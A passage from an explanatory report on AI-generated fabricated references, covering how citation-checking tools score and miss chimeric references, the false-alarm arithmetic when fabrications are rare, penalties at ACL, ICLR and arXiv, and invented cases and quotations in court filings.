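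The first program probably also missed real fabrications. At the revised rate, about eight of the 5,514 references should be fabricated, but none of the 939 it reported missing was. If the rate applies to that sample, the program either accepted the fabricated references or left them among the unknowns. If a fabricated reference was chimeric and had a real title or DOI, the program more likely accepted it.

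### Why comparing authors caught two chimeras in nine

A program can look for chimeric references by comparing the authors as well as the title. In İlter's revised audit, such a comparison flagged only two of the nine. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 60 per cent. Still, the result is surprising, because false authors are common in such references. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found 30 fabricated references in papers on computing education. Seventeen had a real title with false details, and all 17 had at least some invented authors.

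The way checkers score references suggests why they miss these cases. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a tool that finds the closest real paper in Semantic Scholar and calculates:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

Each component runs from 0 to 100. The author score is the percentage of cited authors whose surnames appear in the real paper's author list. A reference counts as "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. If the software cannot extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title score for the missing component.

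A reference scores 83.3, and the tool verifies it, if it has a real title (60 points), one correct author out of three (8.3) and no journal that the software can read (15). If the software also fails to extract the authors, the score is 100. An exact title earns 60 points even when every author and the journal are wrong, so the tool can never call such a reference "likely hallucinated".

Neralla and colleagues tested the tool on 100 known fabrications from papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated" and 28 "partial", and verified six. Two of those six had exactly the score of 83.3 worked out above, and two had no extracted authors. Authors were the best clue, with a mean score of only 8 where the software could read them, and Neralla and colleagues suggest giving them more weight. The company GPTZero had found the 100 fabrications with its own automatic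 checker, and its staff then confirmed them, so the set probably contains few of the chimeras that automatic checkers miss. The set also contains no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100 out of 100.

Giving authors more weight would catch more chimeras, but it would also flag more honest mistakes. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed to disagree with the record in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society. In 225, the author list in the reference was wrong, usually because it left out a name. In 229, the printed reference was correct and the library's data was wrong. For example, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". A strict comparison would flag both groups, while a loose one would accept them along with some of the 17 real titles with invented authors, since seven of those references named at least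 one correct author.

### Five checkers and 104 references

Badalova and Mayr, who work at the German social science institute GESIS, tested five free reference-checking tools on the same 104 references from three documents. They checked each reference by hand and found that 71 were genuine and 33 were problematic. The problems included wrong titles, mismatched authors, incorrect DOIs and mistakes about whether a work had been published.

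| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Problems missed | Genuine references accepted (of 71) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 |

RefChecker, which its developers have also used to scan conference papers, missed only one problematic reference but flagged just over half of the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problematic references. HalRef flagged 77 references, of which 24 (31 per cent) were problematic. Since 32 per cent of all the references were problematic, picking 77 at random would have done about as well.

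Badalova and Mayr blame extraction errors, incomplete metadata and limited database coverage, among other things. HalluCiteChecker, for instance, searches local copies of three collections that mostly cover computing, physics and mathematics, so it is unlikely to find a sociology article. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) divides the job into extracting the reference list, recognising the fields in each reference and matching them with a database. A mistake in either of the first two steps can prevent a perfect match in the third.

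Missing database records may be another source of false alarms. *CheckIfExist* searches Crossref first (Abbonato, 2026). If the best match scores below 70 or shows any discrepancy, the tool also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the three author lists. In the published algorithm, an author counts as confirmed only if all three databases list that person, and the tool flags everyone else as a potential fabrication. If Semantic Scholar has no record of a real article, the tool will therefore flag every author. Abbonato chose this rule because models often insert invented names, but it may explain some of the tool's 34 false alarms.

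Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on how a hallucinated reference is defined. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, compares the rules of several conferences. ICML, a machine-learning conference, calls a reference hallucinated only if no document has a title close to the one cited, so a wrong venue or a few missing authors do not qualify. ICLR, a similar conference, included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". A flag on a real paper with the wrong venue could therefore be a hit under a broad definition and a false alarm under ICML's. *HALLMARK* scores 20 tool configurations under both definitions, and a third time with such references left out. The GESIS definition is broad, so RefChecker's 32 hits were not all invented works.

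### CiteAudit and CITECHECK

Two newer checkers use language models to compare references with search results, which should make them better at recognising harmless differences. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several AI agents. One reads the PDF and extracts the fields of each reference. A second accepts the reference if it closely matches one the system has already verified. Otherwise, a third searches the web, and a judge compares the evidence with the reference. If the judge does not accept the reference, a final agent checks Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI records, and the judge decides again.

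The judge marks each field 1 if it is consistent with the evidence and 0 otherwise, then multiplies the marks. A single zero makes the product zero, so an exact title cannot compensate for false authors as it can in a weighted average. The rules allow for different forms of a name and for changes in venue and year when a journal publishes a preprint. The shortcut through earlier results may be a weakness, because it requires a similarity of only 0.92 and a chimeric reference may come that close to the real one it imitates.

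Shi and colleagues tested the system on 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 that they had falsified, for example by changing a keyword in the title or adding an author. They then tested it on 2,889 genuine and 467 false references from real manuscripts. They gave the same references to GPTZero's commercial checker and to several general AI models, which newer versions have since replaced.

| Checker | False references found, real manuscripts | False alarms, falsified set | False alarms, real manuscripts |
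|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 0.0% | 47.7% |

On the real manuscripts, CiteAudit found 444 of the 467 false references and raised 149 false alarms. Its false alarm rate was about a tenth of the rate RefChecker had in the GESIS test, though the two tests used different references.

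GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the falsified set, which came from clean database entries, but it flagged nearly half of the genuine references from real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial test is realistic because GPTZero caught 72.4 per cent of the false references in both sets. That comparison leaves out the genuine references, on which GPTZero's error rate nearly tripled in real manuscripts. A checker's false alarm rate on clean references is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on a manuscript.

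*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) separates the search from the judgement more strictly. The program looks for the cited work in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex in turn, and then on the web. It accepts a candidate only if the title is similar enough by the Levenshtein measure. An AI model then compares the reference with the candidate and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 7.25 or more means an exact match, and one below 1.25 means a major hallucination, usually an invented work. Scores in between mean a minor hallucination, which is a real work with wrong details. The researchers chose the two thresholds on 190 references and tested the system on 792 others.

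If an arXiv number leads to a real paper whose title differs greatly from the one cited, the program sends the case to a second AI review, which is instructed that a matching identifier does not make a citation correct. Removing this step lowered accuracy from 88.9 to 84.9 per cent. Removing the web search lowered it by six percentage points, which suggests that the scholarly databases alone often failed to return the right paper.

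Khajavi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct. The system scored 98.3 for major hallucinations, 86.1 for exact matches and 81.7 for minor hallucinations. It therefore recognises a wholly invented paper almost every time but has more trouble telling a wrong detail from an acceptable variation, as it must to catch chimeric references.

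The test was easier than real use in at least two ways. All the references came from physics, and 85 per cent led to arXiv, which the databases cover well. The invented references were written by GPT-4o-mini, which was told to include a made-up method, dataset or benchmark and to combine subjects that nobody had combined before. An ordinary invented reference may resemble a real one much more closely. The search step is also slow. It takes 8.7 seconds per reference on average, so checking 10,000 references one after another would take about 24 hours.

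### What happens when fabrications are rare

About a third of the references in the GESIS test were problematic, compared with 14 per cent of those from real manuscripts in CiteAudit and 0.14 per cent in İlter's revised audit. This difference matters more than any difference between the tools, because almost every reference a tool checks in normal use is genuine, and any alarm about a genuine reference is false.

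The formula for a failed registry search can be extended to a checker that misses some fabrications. Let f again be the share of references that are fabricated, d the share of fabrications that the checker detects, and s the share of genuine references that it passes. The checker's precision, the share of flagged references that really are fabricated, is:

precision = d · f / (d · f + (1 − s) · (1 − f))

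At İlter's revised rate, 10,000 references contain about 14 fabrications and 9,986 genuine works. Every row of the table except CiteAudit's uses an assumed detection rate of 97 per cent for fabrications, the rate at which RefChecker detected problems in the GESIS test. The CiteAudit row uses that system's own rate of 95 per cent.

| Genuine references passed | Fabrications found | False alarms | Precision |
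|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (RefChecker, GESIS test) | 14 | about 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 94.8% (CiteAudit, real manuscripts) | 13 | about 515 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 14 | about 100 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 14 | about 10 | 58% |

CiteAudit's precision on the real manuscripts was 75 per cent. With the same error rates, it falls to 2.5 per cent here, only because fabrications are rarer. Even finding every fabrication would add less than one correct flag. For half of its flags to be correct, the checker would have to accept 99.86 per cent of genuine references.

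Surveys in İlter's first sample had an average of 110 references. At a pass rate of 99 per cent, a survey of that length would produce about one false alarm, while a real fabrication would turn up about once in every six or seven surveys. An editor who rejected papers over a single flag would mostly reject honest authors.

The 49 per cent in the first row is not a reliable estimate of RefChecker's usual performance. With 71 genuine references, the confidence interval runs from about 38 to 61 per cent, and the real uncertainty is greater because the references came from only three documents. Badalova and Mayr chose documents they knew contained hallucinated references, and the genuine references in such documents may be untidier than most. The results also depend on the input format and on how the user sets up the extraction software. But even if the true pass rate were 90 per cent, RefChecker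 would raise about 1,000 false alarms in 10,000 references, and its precision would be little more than 1 per cent.

Audits that checked flagged references by hand also found that most pointed to genuine works. Denny and colleagues started with 464 suspicious references, 225 with inconsistent authors and 239 whose titles Semantic Scholar could not match, and confirmed 30 (6.5 per cent) as fabricated. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) describes an audit of 136,471 articles by researchers at Dutch universities. The program looked up each DOI, searched four databases for titles at least 90 per cent similar, and then had an AI model search the web for the rest. The model could only be used to clear references, not to label them as fabricated. People then checked the remaining references by hand, but only in articles with at least two of them. Even then,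 fewer than one in ten of the references they checked were fabricated.

Most of the others had ordinary explanations. They included the older works, translations and reports that registries often lack, as well as conference papers that search engines had not indexed separately, chapters behind paywalls, and articles listed as "forthcoming". In some references, the authors, journal, volume and pages belonged to a real article and only the title was wrong, much as in a chimeric reference. The team contacted several of the researchers and found that the cause was often technical, such as an error in their reference-management software. Veerbeek left these cases out of the count.

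## Conferences and arXiv that penalise invented references

Some conferences now reject papers over invented references, and in May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit papers containing them. Before that, moderators and peer reviewers were responsible for catching invented references, but they rarely looked references up.

### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's volunteer moderators screen each submission for relevance and basic scholarly standards before it goes online, but they do not audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues, who estimated fabrications from the excess of unmatched titles, also examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 per cent of the references in these were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8 per cent of fabricated references passed moderation.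 If both figures describe the same period, the rejected manuscripts held about 6 per cent of all references and 21 per cent of the fabricated ones. The moderators were looking for other faults and caught these references by accident.

Zhao and colleagues examined the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references and found that journals had left 85.3 per cent of the fabrications in place. The figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it shows only how rarely editors and reviewers remove fabrications from papers that get published. It may also be somewhat too high, because some unmatched references are real works that nobody had reason to remove.

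Reviewers at leading AI conferences have also missed invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 that GPTZero found at NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, each read by three to five reviewers, and found the fabrications in 53 (1.1 per cent of those scanned).

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. A program selected references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's venues, and flagged 4,104 whose titles it could not find. The researchers then checked the papers containing those references by hand, stopping at the first confirmed fabrication in each. They found fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent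 conference, 3.7 per cent of papers were affected. These counts are minimums because the search missed most references to other journals and books.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) gives a higher figure, with about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 containing at least two likely hallucinated references. Some award-winning papers had them too. The study ran a new tool, RefChecker, on accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. RefChecker looks each reference up in several databases and searches the web for those it cannot resolve. A reference counted as hallucinated if the work did not exist or if the author list differed substantially from the real one. Differences in venue or year, updates to publication status and minor variants of a name did not count. Usually, fewer than 1 per cent of references failed the check.

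For NeurIPS, that is more than four times GPTZero's share of papers, even though GPTZero counted papers with only one fabrication. Part of the gap must come from the definition, which includes real titles with the wrong authors. False alarms may explain more of it, since RefChecker flagged half of the genuine references in the GESIS test. Requiring two failures per paper gives some protection, but in the count by Sakai and colleagues, only 14 per cent of papers with exactly two flags contained a confirmed fabrication. *GhostCite* compared only titles, checked every flag by hand, and found invalid references in 1.61 per cent of 2025 papers at eight AI and security conferences. The evidence therefore supports an estimate of one or two papers in a hundred better than one in twenty, at least for references to works that do not exist.

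### The rejections at ACL 2026

The organisers of ACL 2026 required every citation to refer to a real work. According to the programme chairs' statement, reviewers noticed many nonexistent references during the review period, and the organisers rejected the submissions that contained them. The chairs ran an automated checker only later, on the final versions of accepted papers. They explained that these papers were about to be published, so the authors no longer had to remain anonymous.

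Programme chairs and senior area chairs, who oversee reviewing in a subject area, then examined every flagged citation. They confirmed that over 100 accepted papers cited works that did not exist, and rejected all of those papers, knowing that some authors might already have booked their travel. The papers must go through the normal resubmission process, a decision made in a meeting with the association's executive and reported in a later update to the statement. The authors could correct the references and resubmit, but they lost their place at the conference.

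Human confirmation was the right precaution because checkers often flag real works. The statement omits the number of flagged citations, so outsiders cannot work out the checker's false alarm rate.

The penalty did more harm than necessary because it came so late. A check at submission would have let authors correct their references before anyone reviewed the paper. Anonymity would be a problem only if the organisers had to send manuscripts to an outside service, but Tay lists several free checkers that run on the user's own computer.

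### The ICLR rule and the arXiv ban

ICLR announced that authors submitting to its 2026 conference must disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the output. It treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them without further review. The organisers used AI-text detectors to pick out suspicious papers, but promised to act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence. Reviewers who submit very poor reviews with invented references can also have their own papers rejected. The organisers said that such rejections had already begun and promised a later update, but gave no number.

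AI-text detectors are a poor way to find invented references, because a person can write the whole text themselves and still paste in a chatbot's bibliography. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR has hired GPTZero to check future submissions for fabricated citations during peer review.

arXiv's penalty is harsher. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced it on the social network X on 14 May 2026. 404 Media quotes the terms. The ban applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors left a language model's output unchecked. His examples were hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes to a summary or an instruction to fill in the real numbers. The authors may not post on arXiv for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each of their papers before arXiv will host it, a requirement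 that Ars Technica (2026) describes as permanent.

| | ACL 2026 | ICLR 2026 | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Citing a work that does not exist | Invented references or other false content | Clear proof of unchecked AI output |
| First screening | Automated citation checker | Area chairs and AI-text detectors | Moderators and automated screening |
| Safeguard | Senior organisers confirm each case | An area chair must find concrete evidence | Authors can appeal |
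| Penalty | Rejection, with normal resubmission | Rejection | One-year ban, then peer review first |

These rules require different proof. The ACL chairs wrote that a nonexistent reference broke their policy whether a person or a model had invented it, so they only had to establish that the work did not exist. arXiv's moderators must also establish that the authors failed to check a model's output, which a registry lookup cannot show. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper on attacks against language models, and at least two papers cite it. An author could have copied that entry without using AI.

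It is unclear how often arXiv has used the ban. Dietterich said in Nature that arXiv had already been penalising violations of its code of conduct and was publicising standard sanctions to deter others. Gault (2026), writing in October about arXiv's measures against low-quality AI papers, lists the ban but does not say how many people it has affected.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the ban widely. He told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026) that the Cornell-led estimates imply thousands of offending manuscripts a year, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, the ban would do little to deter authors.

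The ban would be easier to enforce if a few people produced most of the invented references. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he had informal evidence that a few people produce most AI slop in general. The findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest that invented references are more widely spread. Before 2023, the authors who cited them on arXiv had published 62 per cent less than comparable authors, and by 2025 they were publishing about as much. Most affected papers also contain only a few such references. arXiv could therefore ban its most prolific offenders and still leave most of the fabrications in place.

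### Who pays for checking

The automated part of a check is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about $0.04 per paper. At that price, scanning the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $210, and scanning the 42,000 submissions arXiv received in October 2026 would cost about $1,700.

Confirming the flags costs far more. The *GhostCite* team needed 16 people for about a month to review 2,530 flagged references. If they worked on it full time, each person got through seven or eight a day. The count by Sakai and colleagues shows how much of this work an organiser could save by examining only papers with several flags:

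| Flags per paper | Papers to examine | Affected papers found | Share of all 295 affected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more | 77 | 59 | 20% |
| Three or more | 168 | 96 | 33% |
| Two or more | 694 | 172 | 58% |
| One or more | 2,950 | 295 | 100% |

With a threshold of four, three in four of the examined papers contain invented references, but 80 per cent of the papers with invented references are missed. Examining every flagged paper finds them all, but nine in ten of the papers examined have no invented references. ACL's organisers examined every flagged paper for one conference, whereas arXiv's volunteers would have to do so every month.

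Authors can check references with the least effort, since someone who has read a work can confirm its details in a minute. *GhostCite* reports a survey of researchers that drew 97 responses, 94 of them valid. Of these, 41.5 per cent admitted to copying BibTeX entries, the reference records used by the typesetting system LaTeX, without checking them. Most took their entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7 per cent did not check references thoroughly and 80 per cent had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, and the real figures may be worse because people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

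This carelessness is easy to understand as a calculation. Let p be the probability that an unchecked reference list contains a fabrication, q the probability that the venue catches and punishes it, L the author's loss in that case, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays only if

p · q · L > c

Suppose a paper has 42 references, about the average in the computational linguistics sample, and each takes a minute to check. Then c is 0.7 hours. If p is 3.7 per cent, as at EMNLP 2025, and a rejection loses the author the equivalent of 100 hours, checking is worthwhile once the venue catches more than 19 per cent of offenders. If a tool cuts the work to five minutes, the venue needs to catch only about 2 per cent. But an author who puts p at half a per cent would not find checking by hand worthwhile even if the venue caught every offender. The 100-hour figure is only illustrative, but the example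 suggests that a free checker in the submission system could change authors' behaviour more than a heavier penalty would. In the survey, 70.2 per cent of respondents strongly supported such automatic checks and 3.2 per cent opposed them.

Publishers benefit from a reputation for reliability, but their policies leave most of the responsibility with authors. *GhostCite* notes that *Nature*, *Science* and the engineering publisher IEEE require authors to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure does not identify false references. Some publishers also run checks. *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) reports that the publisher Wiley's platform screens submissions for referencing errors. The British Educational Research Association, whose journals use the platform, lets editors decide whether to reject a paper or ask the author to correct it. The association removed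 19 papers in May 2026. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who reports suspected fabrications in education journals, wants it to retract more.

Finding fabrications after publication can also hurt whoever finds them. India's main research funder will soon require grant applicants to declare their retractions, and the country's university ranking will mark down institutions with many retractions. Sholto David, who investigates image manipulation in scientific papers, told Grove that such rules may discourage universities from retracting their own bad research. Readers gain most from checked references, but they can't tell from a published paper whether anyone looked the references up.

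### Whether an invented reference discredits a paper

Supporters of penalties treat an invented reference as evidence about the rest of the paper. Readers can't watch researchers clean their data or run their statistics, but they can check whether the references exist. Dietterich asked in Nature what else authors have neglected if they neglect something so easy to check. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, told Grove that such papers deserve retraction even if the error was unintentional, because readers can no longer trust the results. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, adds that telling authors that invented references need not affect a paper's validity encourages them to keep taking the risk.

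Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared citing an invented reference to driving three miles an hour over the limit, which deserves a speeding ticket. He told Grove that errors creep in as co-authors pass drafts back and forth. He thinks citing a real work for something it does not say is much worse, because an invented reference is too obviously wrong to do harm. ScienceAlert objects to punishing a whole team. Under arXiv's code, every author is responsible for the entire paper, so one person's invented reference could get dozens or hundreds of colleagues banned.

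Reviewers missed invented references in hundreds of conference papers, and later authors have copied some of those references, so Miller is wrong that they are obvious. Misrepresenting a real source can still do more damage, as Miller says.

A better defence is that honest authors can copy an error from elsewhere. *GhostCite* found 16 conference papers that cite the ICLR 2020 paper on AugMix, an image-classification method, under the same wrong title. It traced the error to the citation button on OpenReview, the website that ICLR uses for peer review. Such a mistake is weak evidence about the quality of anyone's experiments. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue against immediate penalties. They would give authors a checking tool before submission and let them publish corrections afterwards, since reviewers accepted the papers for their substance. Their own paper appeared in the proceedings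 of ACL 2026, whose chairs did impose immediate penalties.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the first view. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected for general faults had 4.5 times the normal rate of fabricated references, so the two problems tend to occur together. The link is too weak to condemn a single paper, as the award winners on RefChecker's list suggest. One untraceable reference is a good reason to ask the authors for a copy of the work. Several in one paper are much harder to explain as a slip, and someone who can't produce any of the cited works has probably not read them. ACL's penalty of rejection with a chance to resubmit fits this evidence better than arXiv's ban, which can restrict a researcher permanently after one offence.

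### Rates since the penalties began

There is still no good evidence that penalties have reduced the number of invented references. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 with no sign of a plateau, and neither *GhostCite* nor the count by Sakai and colleagues goes beyond 2025. Denny and colleagues found that confirmed fabrications at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026, but all 17 were in seven publications, and the conference took place before arXiv announced its ban.

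The ACL case is slightly discouraging. The organisers had a clear rule and had already rejected submissions for breaking it, yet more than 100 accepted papers contained nonexistent references. Sakai and colleagues had found 105 affected papers in the main programme and companion volume of EMNLP 2025. The methods differ, so the two counts can't establish a trend, but there is no obvious fall.

Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault. On 1 October arXiv limited each researcher to two new submissions a month, because a small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This growth leaves moderators less time to look for offenders, but it does not show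 that the ban has failed, because the figures do not measure fabrications.

Zhao and colleagues' method could properly test the effect of arXiv's ban. Researchers could measure the excess of unmatched references on arXiv before and after May 2026, then subtract the change over the same period at a preprint server without a ban. This would remove most of the effect of better AI models and free checkers, which could lower the rate everywhere. It would not show whether authors had started to read what they cite. In the *GhostCite* survey, 13 of 75 AI users admitted to citing AI-suggested papers without reading them, and those references pass every existence check.

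## Invented cases and quotations in court filings

Invented cases still appear in court filings, even though each side's lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes in the other side's brief, a safeguard that journals lack. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Some of the cited cases do not exist. Others are real but do not contain the words that the brief attributes to them, and a registry lookup cannot detect these false quotations.

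### How a citation identifies a case

American lawyers cite a published decision by its place in a printed series, called a reporter. For example, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, begins on page 644 of volume 576 of the United States Reports. A second page number, the pincite, points to the exact passage. The volume, reporter and page together work as a persistent identifier, although they come from the printed page and no agency registers them.

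Many decisions never appear in a reporter and have only a number from a commercial database, such as Westlaw's 2019 WL 1396975. Courts in several other countries number their own decisions, giving each a neutral citation that does not depend on a publisher. For example, 2025 HRTO 2715 is decision number 2715 of the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario for 2025. The European Case Law Identifier (ECLI) adds a code for the country or the EU. ECLI:EU:C:2014:317 is number 317 from the EU's Court of Justice in 2014.

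An invented DOI usually leads nowhere, but an invented legal citation is much more likely to match a real decision because more of the possible citations are in use. If a volume has 1,200 pages and 200 decisions, a page chosen at random has a one-in-six chance of being the first page of a decision. The chance is even higher when citations use serial numbers, since almost any number below the year's last one belongs to a case.

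A false citation can therefore lead to a real but different case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* In another example, a Pennsylvania lawyer cited a state case, "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.", under the Westlaw number above, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. Both citations pass an existence check on the number alone, but an identity check, which compares the case names, catches them.

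### What Charlotin's database counts

In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin started his database in April 2025 to find out how common the problem was.

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it had 2,184 entries. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, or 68 per cent. Of the American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Those involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

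The American share is probably too high, because Charlotin can access US court records more easily than those of other countries. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected or confirmed British cases by October. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, according to National Magazine (2026).

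*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing. The court must normally have found or implied that a party relied on invented content. Most entries concern fake citations, but Charlotin also includes other invented arguments and, at his own discretion, some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and some entries are just warnings. The entries seem fairly reliable. Stanford CIS (2025) reviewed 117 American entries and found two in the wrong category and one duplicate.

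The database cannot give a rate, because it leaves out inventions that no judge noticed or thought worth discussing. It can't easily show a trend either. The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter when Robert wrote, and Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline. But he also keeps finding older decisions. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, about 940 of the 2,334 decisions come from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, so he must have added more than 200 of those older decisions since. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way, and judges often rule months after a lawyer files the brief.

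Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in the models up to November 2025. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of the free ChatGPT service and checked over 8,000 of the resulting citations. The share of false citations was about 25 per cent for the earlier GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 per cent for the best GPT-4o versions of 2024, and 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so Charlotin may still be right about 2026.

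The kinds of errors models make may also be changing. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

### Looking up a citation on CourtListener

CourtListener is a free database of American court opinions run by a non-profit, the Free Law Project. The project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that lets programs check citations against the database. The user sends either a volume, reporter and page, or up to 64,000 characters of text, about 50 pages of a brief. A parser called Eyecite finds the citations in the text and standardises them, so that "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". Eyecite's developers analysed more than 50 million citations to build its list of reporter abbreviations.

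The service searches for each citation among the 18.1 million in the database. That is more than the number of decisions, since one decision can appear in several reporters. It returns a status code and any matching records:

| Citation | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 576 U.S. 644 | 200 | One match, *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| 1 U.S. 200 | 404 | Valid form, but no match |
| 33 Umbrella 422 | 400 | No reporter of that name |
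| 1 H. 150 | 300 | Two matches, because "H." can mean several reporters |

A code of 200 means that the database has a decision under that citation. For 995 F.2d 348, the database would return *Malcolm*, and the user's own program would have to compare that name with the different one in the brief. Such comparisons cause false alarms. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a test of a checker built on the service. The checker correctly flagged the reviewer's made-up citations, but it also rejected real cases because the brief abbreviated their names.

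The checker also rejected real decisions that had only a Westlaw number, giving the same message as for invented ones. According to Vaquill AI's *Is CourtListener Reliable and Free?*, CourtListener holds more than 99 per cent of precedential American case law, meaning decisions that later courts may have to follow. But lawyers also cite unpublished decisions, which lack that status. Liu and colleagues tested checkers mainly on excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022. CourtListener returned nothing for 129 correct citations, roughly one in ten of all the citations in their test set. At that rate, a genuine brief with 40 citations would produce about four false alarms.

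The service also skips statutes, journal articles, and decisions so recent that they have no page number yet. Eyecite's list covers American reporters, so British and Canadian citations are outside its scope. CourtListener has state court opinions but few other state court records, and Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most American cases are in state courts. The lookup also doesn't show whether a later court has overturned a decision, but the Free Law Project is building a free citator, a tool that tracks this.

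Westlaw and LexisNexis already have citators, and they hold many of the unpublished decisions and the official page numbers that a program needs to check a pincite. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query. People without lawyers, who account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database, are the least likely to have access. In Canada, the non-profit CanLII publishes judgments for free, with nearly complete coverage since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

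An AI agent can make up for some of the gaps by searching elsewhere. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to CourtListener and the web, and it wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the 129 missing citations. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly flagged 66 per cent, apparently because it treated a failed lookup as proof that a citation was invented. Overall, GPT-5 found 82.8 per cent of the errors the researchers had planted, but more than half of the passages it flagged contained no planted error.

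### The quotations in *Noland v. Land of the Free*

On 12 September 2025 the California Court of Appeal published its decision in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, an otherwise routine employment case, as a warning to lawyers. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, had sued the owners of two properties over unpaid wages and commissions, and she appealed after the trial judge ruled against her without a trial. The court reported that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in her lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more fabrications. Most of the cited cases existed, but a few did not.

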